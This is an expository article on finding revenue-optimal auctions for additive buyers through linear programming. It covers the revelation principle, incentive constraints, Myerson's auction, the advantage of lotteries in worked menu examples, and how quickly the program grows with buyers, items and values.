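# Computing revenue-optimal auctions for additive buyers by linear programming

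## Selling several items to buyers with private values

A revenue-optimal auction is the selling procedure that earns a seller the highest expected revenue when each buyer knows what the goods are worth to her and the seller does not. Designing one is a problem in mechanism design, the branch of game theory that studies how to choose rules for self-interested people who hold private information. Myerson's *Optimal Auction Design* (1981) solved the problem completely for a single item. There is no comparable theory for several items, as Liu, Liu and Wang note in *Optimal Multi-Item Auctions with I.I.D. Values* (2026), and explicit solutions exist only for special cases. Much of the work has therefore turned to computation. When each buyer has finitely many possible values, the best auction is the solution of a linear program, a kind of optimization problem that standard algorithms solve well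 if it is not too large.

### Buyers, types and priors

A seller has m items and faces n buyers. A buyer is additive if her value for a set of items is the sum of her values for the individual items. For example, an additive buyer who values a lamp at 10 and a chair at 30 values the pair at 40. The assumption rules out cases where one item's value depends on having another, such as a left shoe that is worthless without the right one, or a second lamp that adds little value once she has the first.

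A buyer's type is her list of m values, which only she knows. Everyone else knows the prior, the probability distribution from which her type is drawn. The priors here are finite, with K possible values for each item. A profile consists of one type for each buyer. In the standard model, the types of different buyers are also independent, so a buyer learns nothing about her rivals from her own values.

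*Approximate Revenue Maximization with Multiple Items* (Hart and Nisan, 2012) opens with an example of one buyer and two items, each worth 1 or 2 to her with probability 1/2, independently of the other. She has four equally likely types: (1,1), (1,2), (2,1) and (2,2). If the seller prices the items separately, a price of 1 always sells and a price of 2 sells half the time, so each item brings in an expected revenue of 1, for a total of 2. If the seller offers only the grand bundle, both items together, at a price of 3, three of the four types accept, and expected revenue is 3 × 3/4 = 2.25.

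Bundling earns more here even though the two values are independent, because a high value for one item can offset a low value for the other. The sum of the two values reaches 3 with probability 3/4, while a single value reaches 2 with probability only 1/2. Bundling does not always earn more, however. If the possible values are 0 and 1 instead, Hart and Nisan find that separate prices earn 1 and the best bundle price earns only 3/4.

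### Direct mechanisms and truthful reports

A seller could post prices, collect sealed bids or run an ascending auction over many rounds, and nothing limits how elaborate the rules may become. The search for the best procedure is manageable only because a much smaller class is enough. In a direct mechanism every buyer reports a type, and the rules map the reported profile v to a probability $x_{ij}(v)$ that buyer i receives item j and a payment $p_i(v)$. For each item the probabilities add up to at most 1 over the buyers. A buyer's utility is her value minus her payment,

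$$\sum_j t_j\,x_{ij}(v) - p_i(v),$$

where t is her true type. A half chance of an item worth 2 counts as 1. Since values add up, only the separate winning probabilities matter to her, and it makes no difference whether she tends to win two items together or one at a time.

The revelation principle allows the restriction. For any auction and any equilibrium of it, meaning strategies where no buyer gains by changing hers alone, there is a direct mechanism in which buyers report their types and receive the outcome that their strategies for those types would have produced in the original auction. If a buyer could gain by misreporting, then, as Myerson argues, she could have gained in the original auction by "lying to herself" and playing as some other type would, which contradicts the equilibrium. So every equilibrium outcome of any auction is also the outcome of a direct mechanism in which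 honesty is an equilibrium. For example, selling the bundle at price 3 becomes the rule that a buyer who reports (1,1) gets nothing and pays nothing, while a buyer who reports any other type gets both items and pays 3.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the background paper to that year's economics prize, traces the first version of the revelation principle to Allan Gibbard in 1973. It also points out that the principle doesn't rule out equilibria other than the honest one, and buyers might settle on a worse one.

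Honesty can be optimal in a stronger or a weaker sense. A mechanism is dominant-strategy incentive compatible (DSIC) if truthful reporting is best for each buyer whatever the others report:

$$t\cdot x_i(t,v_{-i}) - p_i(t,v_{-i}) \;\ge\; t\cdot x_i(t',v_{-i}) - p_i(t',v_{-i})$$

for every buyer i, every true type t, every possible lie t′ and every list $v_{-i}$ of the others' reports. It is Bayesian incentive compatible (BIC) if the inequality holds on average over $v_{-i}$, when the others report truthfully and their types follow the prior.

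An example with one item and two buyers shows that a mechanism can be BIC without being DSIC. Suppose each buyer independently values the item at 1 or 2 with equal probability. The higher report wins, with ties settled by a coin toss, and the winner pays 1 if she reported 1 and 5/3 if she reported 2. If a buyer with value 2 reports truthfully, she wins with probability 3/4 and gains 1/3 when she wins, for an average gain of 1/4. If she reports 1, she wins with probability 1/4 and gains 1 when she wins, so her average gain is also 1/4. Lying doesn't increase her average gain, and the mechanism is BIC. But if she learns that her rival has reported 1, telling the truth earns her 1/3 for certain, while reporting 1 earns her 1/2 on average, so the mechanism is not DSIC.

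Buyers must also be willing to take part. Individual rationality (IR) requires a truthful buyer to have nonnegative utility, either at every profile (ex post) or on average over the others' types (interim). Suppose the auction just described replaced the price of 1 with a fee of 1/4 for everyone who reports 1, whether or not they win. A buyer with value 1 wins a quarter of the time, so she breaks even on average and interim IR holds. But when her rival reports 2, she pays 1/4 and gets nothing, which violates ex post IR. *Discrete Single-Parameter Optimal Auction Design* (Giannakopoulos and Hahn, 2024) adds "abstain" to the possible reports, with no item and no payment. IR then becomes the truthfulness constraint that a buyer can't gain by reporting "abstain" instead of her type.

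Every DSIC mechanism is BIC, and ex post IR implies interim IR, so the optimal revenue under BIC and interim IR is at least as high as under DSIC and ex post IR. With a single buyer, the two sets of requirements are the same because there are no other buyers' reports to fix or average over.

### One item: Myerson's auction

For a single item, Myerson's solution replaces each buyer's value by a corrected number, her virtual value. Myerson worked with a continuous range of values. For a finite prior with values $a_1 < \dots < a_K$ the formula is

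$$\varphi(a_k) = a_k - (a_{k+1}-a_k)\,\frac{\Pr[\text{value} > a_k]}{\Pr[\text{value} = a_k]}, \qquad \varphi(a_K)=a_K.$$

The subtracted term is the cost of selling to a buyer with value $a_k$, because a buyer with a higher value could pretend to have $a_k$, and the seller must leave her enough utility to deter her. The optimal auction gives the item to the buyer with the highest virtual value, or to nobody if all virtual values are negative. The winner pays the lowest value she could have reported and still won. If virtual values ever decrease as values rise, the seller first removes the decrease by averaging them over a suitable range, a step called ironing.

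With values 1 and 2, equally likely, φ(1) = 1 − 1 = 0 and φ(2) = 2. Selling to a buyer with value 1 doesn't change the expected revenue, which is why the prices 1 and 2 tied in Hart and Nisan's example. In Myerson's example, values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 100. The virtual value of t is 2t − 100, which is negative below 50, so the best auction sells to the highest bidder at the second-highest bid, with a reserve price of 50. With n buyers, the item stays unsold with probability (1/2)ⁿ, even though somebody would almost certainly have paid something for it. The seller accepts these lost sales because the reserve price raises revenue in other cases.

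With a single item, the optimal auction never needs to randomize, and although it is DSIC, no BIC mechanism earns more. Giannakopoulos and Hahn prove both properties for finite priors. Neither holds in general with two or more items.

### Why the method stops at one item

With one item, buyer types can be ordered by value. If higher values win at least as often as lower ones, preventing each type from reporting the next lower value is enough to rule out all other profitable lies. The virtual-value formula depends on this, so the only gap between values that appears in it is the one between $a_k$ and $a_{k+1}$.

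With two items, a type is a pair of numbers, and (1,2) is neither above nor below (2,1). Even when one type is higher than another, its best misreport depends on what the auction gives the other types. The table compares two truthful auctions for the single buyer who values each item at 1 or 2. Both auctions sell both items to type (2,2) for 3, so she gets a utility of 1 from reporting truthfully.

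| Report | First auction | Utility of (2,2) from this report | Second auction | Utility of (2,2) from this report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | nothing, pays 0 | 0 | each item with probability 1/2, pays 1 | 1 |
| (1,2) | both items, pays 3 | 1 | item 2, pays 1.50 | 0.50 |
| (2,1) | both items, pays 3 | 1 | item 1, pays 1.50 | 0.50 |
| (2,2) | both items, pays 3 | 1 | both items, pays 3 | 1 |

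In the first auction, type (2,2) does equally well by reporting truthfully or posing as one of the middle types, but would do worse by posing as (1,1). In the second, the binding constraint is the one that stops her from posing as (1,1), and she would do worse by posing as a middle type. The second auction earns only 1.75 on average, less than the first, but someone looking for the optimal auction cannot know beforehand which pattern it will have.

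*Multidimensional Screening After 37 years* (Rochet, 2024) describes a circular problem. The seller needs to know which constraints bind to compute the virtual values, and needs the virtual values to choose the allocation, but the allocation determines which constraints bind. *A General Solution to the Quasi Linear Screening Problem* (Carlier, Dupuis and colleagues, 2024) gives the same reason for the lack of a general formula and uses numerical algorithms instead.

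The terms of an optimal auction can be strange and hard to guess from the prior. For two independent items, each worth 1, 2 or 4 with probabilities 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3, Hart and Nisan report that the unique optimum offers the buyer either the pair for 4 or a lottery ticket for 1 that wins an item of the buyer's choice with probability 1/2. Every auction without lotteries earns strictly less.

### Linear programs and their duals

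A linear program maximizes or minimizes a linear expression in finitely many variables, subject to linear equations and inequalities. Myerson observed that auction design is a linear program when buyers have finitely many possible values, because expected revenue and the conditions for supply, truthfulness and participation are all linear in the allocation probabilities and payments. In his example, two buyers have correlated values of 10 or 100. The maximum expected revenue is 70, but the auction that achieves it sometimes requires the seller to pay the buyers. Forbidding such payments adds a few linear inequalities and lowers the maximum to 66⅔.

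Every linear program has a partner, its dual, which produces proofs of optimality. Rock-paper-scissors, which Roughgarden (2017) uses in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, shows how. One player, Alice, must announce the probabilities r, q and s with which she will play rock, paper and scissors, and her opponent then picks a reply. A win pays her 1 and a loss costs her 1. She wants the largest payoff v that she can guarantee, so v must satisfy

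- v ≤ q − s, if the reply is rock;
- v ≤ s − r, if the reply is paper;
- v ≤ r − q, if the reply is scissors.

If we weight each inequality by 1/3 and add them, the right-hand sides cancel, which leaves v ≤ 0. No strategy can therefore guarantee more than 0. Playing each move with probability 1/3 guarantees 0, so it is optimal.

The dual program finds the weights that give the lowest such bound. Any admissible weights give a valid bound (weak duality), and the lowest bound equals the optimum (strong duality). A constraint with positive weight in an optimal dual solution holds with equality in every optimal solution of the original program. An auction has a constraint for each lie a buyer could tell, so the weights show which lies limit revenue. In the one-item method, these lies are assumed to be known, but with several items they aren't known in advance.

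### What makes a problem hard

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most some fixed power of the length of its input. Linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, but the input is the whole program, including every variable and constraint. A seller can describe thirty items in one line if each is independently worth 1 or 2 to the buyer, but the buyer then has 2³⁰ possible types, more than a billion.

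Some problems have no known polynomial-time algorithm. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is quick, but no known method of finding one is much faster than trying all groups. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Whether any such algorithm exists is the P versus NP question, still open in December 2026.

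The class #P (read "sharp P") consists of the corresponding counting problems, which ask how many solutions there are. For example, the counting version of subset sum asks how many subsets of a list of positive integers add up to a given target. For the list 1, 2, 3, 4 and the target 5, the answer is two (1 + 4 and 2 + 3). No polynomial-time algorithm is known for long lists of large numbers. A problem is #P-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in #P. #P-hardness is at least as strong a condition as NP-hardness, because counting the solutions also determines whether there are any.

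A #P-hardness result is strong evidence against a fast algorithm, but it doesn't prove that none exists. Although Anthropic published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, in November 2026, Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that it is still unknown whether polynomial-time algorithms can compute the functions in #P.

For an auction, one might want to compute the optimal revenue, which is a single number, or an optimal mechanism. A list of the mechanism's outcomes for all profiles could be extremely long, so Liu and colleagues ask only for a procedure that takes any one profile of reports and returns the winning probabilities and payments in polynomial time.

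## The linear program, written out

With a finite prior, a direct mechanism is a finite table of the winning probabilities $x_{ij}(v)$ and payments $p_i(v)$ at every profile $v$. These entries are the variables of a linear program, and the optimal auction is the table with the highest expected revenue among those that satisfy all the constraints.

### The program under DSIC

Let f(v) be the probability of profile v under the prior. If the seller wants an auction that is DSIC and ex post IR, the program is

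$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{maximize}\quad & \sum_v f(v)\sum_i p_i(v) \\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_i x_{ij}(v) \le 1 && \text{for all } j, v && \text{(supply)}\\
& t\cdot x_i(t,v_{-i}) - p_i(t,v_{-i}) \ge t\cdot x_i(t',v_{-i}) - p_i(t',v_{-i}) && \text{for all } i, t, t', v_{-i} && \text{(incentives)}\\
& t\cdot x_i(t,v_{-i}) - p_i(t,v_{-i}) \ge 0 && \text{for all } i, t, v_{-i} && \text{(participation)}\\
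& x_{ij}(v) \ge 0 && \text{for all } i, j, v.
\end{aligned}
$$

The objective is expected revenue, the sum over all profiles of the total payment at each profile times the probability of that profile. We can treat reports as true types because the incentive constraints make truthful reporting optimal.

The supply constraint keeps the seller from promising an item more than once. The probabilities may sum to less than 1, in which case the seller sometimes keeps the item, as in Myerson's auction with a reserve price. Since no probability is negative, the constraint also keeps each one at or below 1.

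The program has one incentive constraint for each combination of buyer, true type t, false report t′ and list of the other buyers' reports. The left side is the buyer's utility from reporting t, and the right side is her utility from reporting t′. The same t multiplies the allocation on both sides because a lie changes what the buyer gets and pays but not what the items are worth to her.

Without the participation constraint, the program would have no maximum. The seller could raise every payment by the same amount, however large, and every incentive constraint would still hold, because both of its sides would fall by that amount.

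The program allows negative payments, but they cannot increase the seller's maximum revenue here. To show this, Liu and colleagues consider a buyer's lowest type, which has the smallest possible value for every item. Holding the others' reports fixed, they raise all of the buyer's payments by the lowest type's utility, which reduces that type's utility to 0. The incentive constraints still hold because all payments rise equally. Every higher type still has nonnegative utility, since it could report the lowest type and do at least as well as that type does. If any report now came with a negative payment, the lowest type would gain by making that report, so no payment is negative. Every payment therefore lies between 0 and the buyer's value for what she receives. Because all variables are bounded, an optimal mechanism exists, and its revenue is rational if the values and probabilities are rational.

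Giannakopoulos and Hahn let a buyer report "abstain", which makes the right side of the incentive constraint 0. The participation constraint is then the special case of the incentive constraint in which t′ is "abstain". *The Complexity of Optimal Mechanism Design* (Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Tzamos, 2013) uses the same device for a single buyer and calls it "stay home". No buyer has "abstain" as her true type, so "abstain" appears only on the right side.

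### The program under BIC

For a BIC and interim IR auction, the objective and the supply constraint stay as they are. The other two constraints now hold on average over the other buyers' types. Write $f_{-i}(v_{-i})$ for the probability of the others' types, and

$$U_i(t \to t') = \sum_{v_{-i}} f_{-i}(v_{-i})\,\big[\,t\cdot x_i(t',v_{-i}) - p_i(t',v_{-i})\,\big]$$

for the average utility of a buyer with type t who reports t′. The new constraints are

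$$U_i(t\to t) \ge U_i(t\to t') \quad\text{and}\quad U_i(t \to t)\ge 0 \qquad\text{for all } i, t, t'.$$

Each of these constraints is a weighted average of constraints from the DSIC program, so every solution of that program is also a solution of this one. If the types of different buyers were correlated, $f_{-i}$ would have to be the probability of the others' types given $t$, and the constraints would still be linear.

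The supply limit must hold at every profile, so we can't average it in the same way. If the seller has promised the lamp to two buyers at one profile, leaving it unsold at another doesn't help.

Payments are more flexible, since in the BIC program $p_i$ needs to depend only on buyer i's own report. Mertzanidis and Terzoglou (2024), in *Hallucinating Flows for Optimal Mechanisms*, point out that a BIC auction can charge each buyer the average payment for her report, whatever the others report. In the earlier example, two buyers value a single item at 1 or 2, and the winner pays 1 or 5/3 depending on her own report. A buyer who reports 2 wins with probability 3/4 and pays 5/4 on average, while one who reports 1 pays 1/4 on average. The seller can charge these amounts up front, whether or not the buyer wins. Average utilities and the expected revenue of 3/2 don't change, but the auction is now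 only interim IR.

### Why it is linear

In a linear program, variables can be multiplied by constants and added together, but not multiplied by one another. The probabilities f(v) are constants because the prior is known. The types are also constants, because the seller knows the list of possible types, though not which one a buyer has, and the program has a separate constraint for each type. The only variables are the x's and p's, and the program never multiplies one by another.

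The program's linearity depends on the choice of variables. Suppose a seller has a single item, worth 1 or 2 to the buyer with equal probability, and the unknown is the posted price q. Expected revenue is q for q ≤ 1, q/2 for 1 < q ≤ 2, and 0 for q > 2, so it jumps at 1 and 2 and is not linear in q. The jumps arise because revenue is the price times the probability of a sale, which itself depends on the price. The program avoids this product because $p_i(v)$ is the buyer's whole expected payment at a profile, and the incentive constraints account for how the buyer responds.

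In practice, linearity means that if the seller tosses a coin to choose between two truthful auctions, the combined procedure is also truthful, and its expected revenue is the average of theirs.

### What additivity contributes

Because an additive buyer cares only about her chance of getting each item, $t\cdot x_i$ is her exact expected value. The seller can deliver any probabilities that satisfy the supply constraint by drawing one random number between 0 and 1 for each item. Suppose buyer 1 should win the lamp with probability 0.5 and buyer 2 with probability 0.3. Buyer 1 gets it if the number is below 0.5, buyer 2 gets it if the number is between 0.5 and 0.8, and otherwise the seller keeps it. The buyers' intervals fit between 0 and 1 exactly when their probabilities add up to at most 1.

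For buyers who aren't additive, the probability of getting each item is not enough to determine what a lottery is worth. Consider two lotteries over a pair of shoes. One gives both shoes on heads and nothing on tails. The other gives the left shoe on heads and the right shoe on tails. Each shoe has probability 1/2 in both lotteries, so an additive buyer values the lotteries equally. But the second lottery is worthless to someone who needs a matching pair. A unit-demand buyer can have the opposite preference. *A Duality-Based Unified Approach to Bayesian Mechanism Design* (Cai, Devanur and Weinberg, 2018) defines such a buyer as one who values a set at the value of its best item. If she values each of two lamps at 10, a coin toss between both lamps and nothing is worth 5 to her, and a coin toss between one lamp and the other is worth 10.

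The auction problem for such buyers is still a linear program, but at each profile it needs a variable for the probability of each complete allocation, which specifies who gets every item. With n buyers and m items there are $(n+1)^m$ allocations, since each item can go to any buyer or to nobody. Two buyers and ten items require 59,049 of these variables at every profile, compared with 20 winning probabilities for additive buyers.

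### Automated mechanism design

The general form of the program comes from a computer science paper, *Complexity of Mechanism Design* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2002), which proposed having a computer find the best rules for each particular setting instead of looking for rules that work well everywhere. Conitzer and Sandholm called this automated mechanism design. The input is a finite list of outcomes, a finite list of types for each participant with their probabilities, and each type's utility for each outcome. The variables are the probabilities of the outcomes at each profile of types, and the incentive constraints can be either dominant-strategy or Bayesian.

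This first program had no seller, payments or participation constraints, and a typical objective was the participants' total utility. *Self-interested Automated Mechanism Design and Implications for Optimal Combinatorial Auctions* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2004) introduced revenue as an objective. It also added payments and a fallback outcome, worth zero to everyone, for those who decline to take part. Setting this value to zero loses no generality, because adding a constant to all of a type's utilities doesn't affect that type's decisions. Liu and colleagues credit the finite-type program to the 2002 paper, while Daskalakis and colleagues call their single-buyer version "folklore".

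Conitzer and Sandholm ran their programs on CPLEX, a commercial solver. *Applications of Automated Mechanism Design* reports that for a single item, the result was Myerson's auction. A less familiar result appears in *Automated Mechanism Design*, a chapter of Conitzer's thesis, where an arbitrator has to decide which of two divorcing spouses gets a painting. Each spouse is strongly attached to it with probability 0.2 and otherwise cares little, and both would hate to see it destroyed. The arbitrator wants to maximize their total utility and can't use payments. In the best Bayesian mechanism, if both spouses claim a strong attachment, the arbitrator burns the painting with probability 0.45, which deters a spouse who cares little from claiming a strong attachment.

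### Deterministic auctions and integer programs

A seller might prefer an auction without lotteries, which requires every $x_{ij}(v)$ to be 0 or 1 but still allows payments to be any number. The result is a mixed integer program, and no polynomial-time algorithm is known for such programs in general. The coin-toss argument no longer applies, because the average of two deterministic auctions is usually not deterministic.

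Conitzer and Sandholm proved in a 2002 paper that finding the best deterministic mechanism is NP-hard with only two participants, under both notions of truthfulness. The linear program finds the best randomized mechanism for the same instances in polynomial time. They also noted that if lotteries never improved on deterministic mechanisms, the linear program would give the answer to the deterministic problem too, and P would equal NP.

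Their 2004 paper proved the corresponding result for revenue, for a single buyer whose types are equally likely. The proof encodes an NP-hard logic puzzle as an auction. The puzzle gives a list of clauses, such as "A is true or B is false", and the task is to set each variable to true or false so that as few clauses as possible hold. The buyer in the auction is unit-demand and has T types, one for each variable and one for each clause.

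- For each variable the seller has two goods, "true" and "false". The variable's type values either of them at T.
- For each clause the seller has a special good, which the clause's type values at T + 1. She also values at T + 1 any "true" or "false" good that would make her clause hold.

The best deterministic auction sells each variable's type either the "true" good or the "false" good at a price of T, and these choices set the values of the variables. If a clause holds under that setting, the clause's type can buy one of these goods for T, so the seller can't charge her T + 1. If the clause fails, she pays T + 1 for her special good. The seller therefore earns the most by making as few clauses hold as possible, which is the original problem.

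Lotteries remove the difficulty. The seller can offer a buyer of each variable's type a coin toss between the goods "true" and "false" for T, which the buyer is still willing to pay. A buyer of a clause's type wants only one of the two goods (a clause that accepts both always holds and can be left out), so the coin toss is worth only (T + 1)/2 to her and she won't buy it for T. Buyers of every clause's type then pay T + 1.

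The 0-or-1 requirement sometimes doesn't reduce revenue. *Optimal Deterministic Auctions with Correlated Priors* (2010), by Papadimitriou and Pierrakos, studies the sale of one item to buyers with correlated values. With two buyers, dropping the requirement gives a linear program that always has an optimal solution of zeros and ones, so the best deterministic auction is also the best overall. With three buyers, finding the best deterministic auction is intractable, though the best randomized auction can be found in polynomial time.

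The 2004 reduction uses a unit-demand buyer, so it doesn't settle the additive case. *On the Complexity of Simple and Optimal Deterministic Mechanisms* (2017) analyses an integer program of this kind for one additive buyer, and Liu and colleagues cite its result as showing that finding the best deterministic mechanism is also intractable for such a buyer. In practice, exact programs soon became too large. According to *Sample Complexity of Automated Mechanism Design* (2016), the field moved on to searching within families of auctions described by a few parameters.

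### Two values, 1 or 2, for each item

With a single buyer, a solution of the program can be read as a menu. Each type's allocation and payment form one entry, and the incentive constraints ensure that each type likes her own entry best. *Simple and Nearly Optimal Multi-Item Auctions* (Cai and Huang, 2012) states the general rule, called the taxation principle: an auction is dominant-strategy truthful exactly when each buyer gets her favorite entry from a menu that depends only on the others' reports.

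For hand calculation, it helps to follow Daskalakis and colleagues and replace the payment p(t) by the utility u(t) = t·x(t) − p(t). The objective becomes the expected value of t·x(t) − u(t), which is the value the seller delivers minus the utility the buyer keeps. The incentive constraint becomes

$$u(t) \ge u(t') + (t-t')\cdot x(t').$$

A buyer who poses as t′ gets the utility of t′, plus the difference between their values for whatever t′ receives.

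Take Hart and Nisan's buyer, who values each of two items at 1 or 2 with equal probability. The program has 12 variables, namely two probabilities and one payment for each of four types. It has 12 incentive constraints, since each type has three possible lies, and four participation constraints. Selling only the pair at a price of 3, which earns 9/4 against 2 for separate prices, satisfies all of them:

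| Type | Value of the pair | Utility from buying at 3 | Choice | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 2 | −1 | nothing | 0 |
| (1,2) | 3 | 0 | the pair | 3 |
| (2,1) | 3 | 0 | the pair | 3 |
| (2,2) | 4 | 1 | the pair | 3 |

The middle types are indifferent between buying and not buying, and the revenue of 9/4 assumes that they buy. The program allows this because its constraints are weak inequalities. A cautious seller can break the ties by lowering the price to 2.99, which brings revenue to 2.2425. Daskalakis and colleagues describe a similar fix for menus in general, using small rebates that grow with the payment so that an indifferent buyer picks the more expensive entry.

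The menu sells nothing to type (1,1), who would pay up to 2 for the pair. Suppose the seller instead offers her each item with probability q for a total of 2q, which is what the lottery is worth to her. Type (1,2) values the same lottery at 3q and would gain q by choosing it, so the price of the pair has to fall to 3 − q. The seller gains 2q when the buyer is (1,1), with probability 1/4, and loses q otherwise, with probability 3/4, so expected revenue falls by q/4. This rules out only one way of improving the menu. Showing that no truthful mechanism earns more than 9/4 requires the dual program.

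### A prior that calls for a lottery

Now let item 1 be worth 1 or 2 and item 2 be worth 1 or 3, again independently and with equal probabilities. Daskalakis and colleagues give the optimal menu, which offers the pair for 4 and a lottery for 2.50. The lottery gives item 1 for certain and item 2 with probability 1/2. The table shows each type's utility from each option.

| Type | Nothing | Lottery at 2.50 | Pair at 4 | Choice | Payment |
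|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 0 | −1 | −2 | nothing | 0 |
| (2,1) | 0 | 0 | −1 | the lottery | 2.50 |
| (1,3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | the pair | 4 |
| (2,3) | 0 | 1 | 1 | the pair | 4 |

Expected revenue is (0 + 2.50 + 4 + 4)/4 = 2.625. Type (2,1) is indifferent between the lottery and nothing, (2,3) between the lottery and the pair, and (1,3) among all three options. As before, an indifferent buyer chooses the most expensive option.

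Without lotteries, the seller can earn at most 2.50, because the payments of all four types total at most 10.

Types (1,3) and (2,3) together pay at most 8. If (1,3) gets item 1, then (2,3) could pose as her and gain at least 1, so neither pays more than 4. If (1,3) doesn't get item 1, she pays at most 3, and (2,3) pays at most 5.

If neither (1,1) nor (2,1) gets item 2, these two types together pay at most 2. Either (1,1) gets item 1 and both types pay at most 1 each, or (1,1) gets nothing and (2,1) pays at most 2. Including the other types' payments, the total is at most 10. If the seller gives item 2 to (1,1) or (2,1), the types who value it at 3 can pose as the type that gets it and gain at least 2 more than that type does. Checking the cases shows that the total is then at most 9, which the seller can collect by offering only the pair at a price of 3. One menu that reaches 10 offers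 item 1 for 2 and the pair for 4.

The lottery improves on this last menu by adding a chance of item 2 to the cheaper entry. Let the chance be q and the price 2 + q, so that type (2,1) still just breaks even. As q rises from 0, the seller collects more from her. For types who value item 2 at 3, the change raises the utility of the cheaper entry by 3q − q = 2q. Type (1,3) would have lost 1 by buying item 1 alone for 2, and type (2,3) would have broken even on it but gets a utility of 1 from the pair, so neither has a reason to switch from the pair until 2q exceeds 1. Up to q = 1/2, the seller therefore gains revenue from type (2,1) without lowering the price of the pair. Beyond that point the price of the pair has to fall to 5 − 2q, which reduces the revenue from both types who buy it.

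| Chance q of item 2 | Price of the cheaper entry | Price of the pair | Expected revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 2.50 |
| 1/4 | 2.25 | 4 | 2.5625 |
| 1/2 | 2.50 | 4 | 2.625 |
| 3/4 | 2.75 | 3.50 | 2.4375 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.25 |

A deterministic auction allows only q = 0 or q = 1, but the best q lies between them. The lottery withholds half the chance of item 2, which lowers the entry's value by 0.50 for type (2,1) but by 1.50 for a buyer who values the item at 3. This keeps the low-priced entry unattractive to buyers who would pay more.

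The lottery raises revenue by 5 percent in this example, but the gain can be far larger when the values of the two items are correlated. Cai, Devanur and Weinberg cite priors for a single additive buyer under which the optimal revenue is infinite but no deterministic mechanism earns more than 1. Such a prior needs infinitely many types, because with finitely many, the buyer's expected value for the pair is finite and revenue can't exceed it.

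## How the program grows with buyers, items and values

The examples worked by hand so far had one buyer, two items and two possible values per item, and their programs had 12 variables. The same formulas describe the optimal auction for any number of buyers, items and values, but as these numbers grow, the program soon becomes too large to solve or even write down.

### Counting variables and constraints

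If each of n buyers has K possible values for each of m items, each buyer has $K^m$ possible types, because any value for one item can occur with any value for another. The n buyers together have $K^{nm}$ possible type profiles.

The DSIC program has nm winning probabilities and n payments at each profile, for a total of

$$n(m+1)K^{nm}$$

variables. A buyer's true type and the others' reports together make up a profile, and at each profile she has $K^m-1$ possible lies, each with its own constraint. The number of incentive constraints is therefore

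$$nK^{nm}(K^m-1).$$

There are also $nK^{nm}$ participation constraints and $mK^{nm}$ supply constraints, usually far fewer.

The BIC program averages over the other buyers' reports, so it has only $nK^m(K^m-1)$ incentive constraints and needs only $nK^m$ payments. But the supply limits must hold for every combination of reports, so the program still has all $nmK^{nm}$ winning probabilities.

| Buyers n | Items m | Values K | Profiles | DSIC variables | DSIC incentive constraints | BIC incentive constraints |
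|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 1,024 | 11,264 | 1.05 million | 1.05 million |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 625 | 3,750 | 30,000 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 10,000 | 60,000 | 1.98 million | 19,800 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 15,625 | 125,000 | 3.9 million | 31,000 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 1.95 million | 23 million | 727 million | 46,500 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 1.05 million | 31 million | 31 million | 120 |

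The BIC counts in the last column can understate the size of the program. With ten buyers, two items and two values, the BIC program has only 120 incentive constraints but 21 million winning probabilities. Each constraint involves about a million variables because it averages over 262,144 lists of the other buyers' reports, while a DSIC constraint for two items involves only six variables. The next section explains how a BIC program can use the reduced form, a buyer's average chance of winning each item, in place of the winning probabilities at every profile.

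### Growth in n, in m and in K

Adding a buyer multiplies the number of profiles by $K^m$. With three items and five values per item, going from two buyers to three multiplies it by 125. The numbers of variables and incentive constraints each grow almost 190-fold, because each profile also contains three buyers instead of two.

Adding an item multiplies the number of profiles by $K^n$ and gives each buyer about $K$ times as many possible lies. For two buyers with five values per item, adding a third item increases the number of variables from 3,750 to 125,000 and the number of incentive constraints from 30,000 to 3.9 million.

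For fixed n and m, the number of variables is proportional to $K^{nm}$ and the number of incentive constraints is roughly proportional to $K^{(n+1)m}$. With two buyers and two items, these are $K^4$ and roughly $K^6$, so going from 5 values to 10 multiplies the variables by 16 and the incentive constraints by 66. The program therefore grows polynomially in K but exponentially in n and in m.

Whether a program of this size counts as efficient depends on the length of the prior's description. If a single buyer's values for different items are correlated arbitrarily, the seller has to list a probability for each of the buyer's $K^m$ types. Cai (2014) points out in *Lecture 11* of a course on algorithmic game theory that the program for one buyer is polynomial in the length of this list. With several buyers, the lists have only $nK^m$ entries in total, but the program has $K^{nm}$ profiles, so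 it "takes exponential time to even write down". The gap is larger when the items' values are independent. For three buyers, three items and five values, 45 values and their 45 probabilities describe the whole prior, but the DSIC program has 23 million variables.

### A program that took 69 hours

Dütting, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning*, timed the linear program for two additive buyers and three items. Each value was uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and they divided this range into five bins to make the program finite. The program had the 125,000 variables given in the table and about four million constraints. Gurobi, a commercial solver, took 69 hours to solve it. They had not solved the program for a finer grid after more than a week.

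The linear program was compared with RegretNet, a neural network that computes winning probabilities and payments from the buyers' reports. RegretNet took about nine hours to train. The linear program's auction had higher revenue in the test, 1.53 against 1.291, but was less truthful. Its regret, the most a buyer could gain by lying, averaged 0.019, compared with less than 0.001 for RegretNet. Truthful buyers also lost money in some cases under the linear program's auction, and this IR violation averaged 0.027. RegretNet had no IR violations because it never charges a buyer more than her reported value for what she receives.

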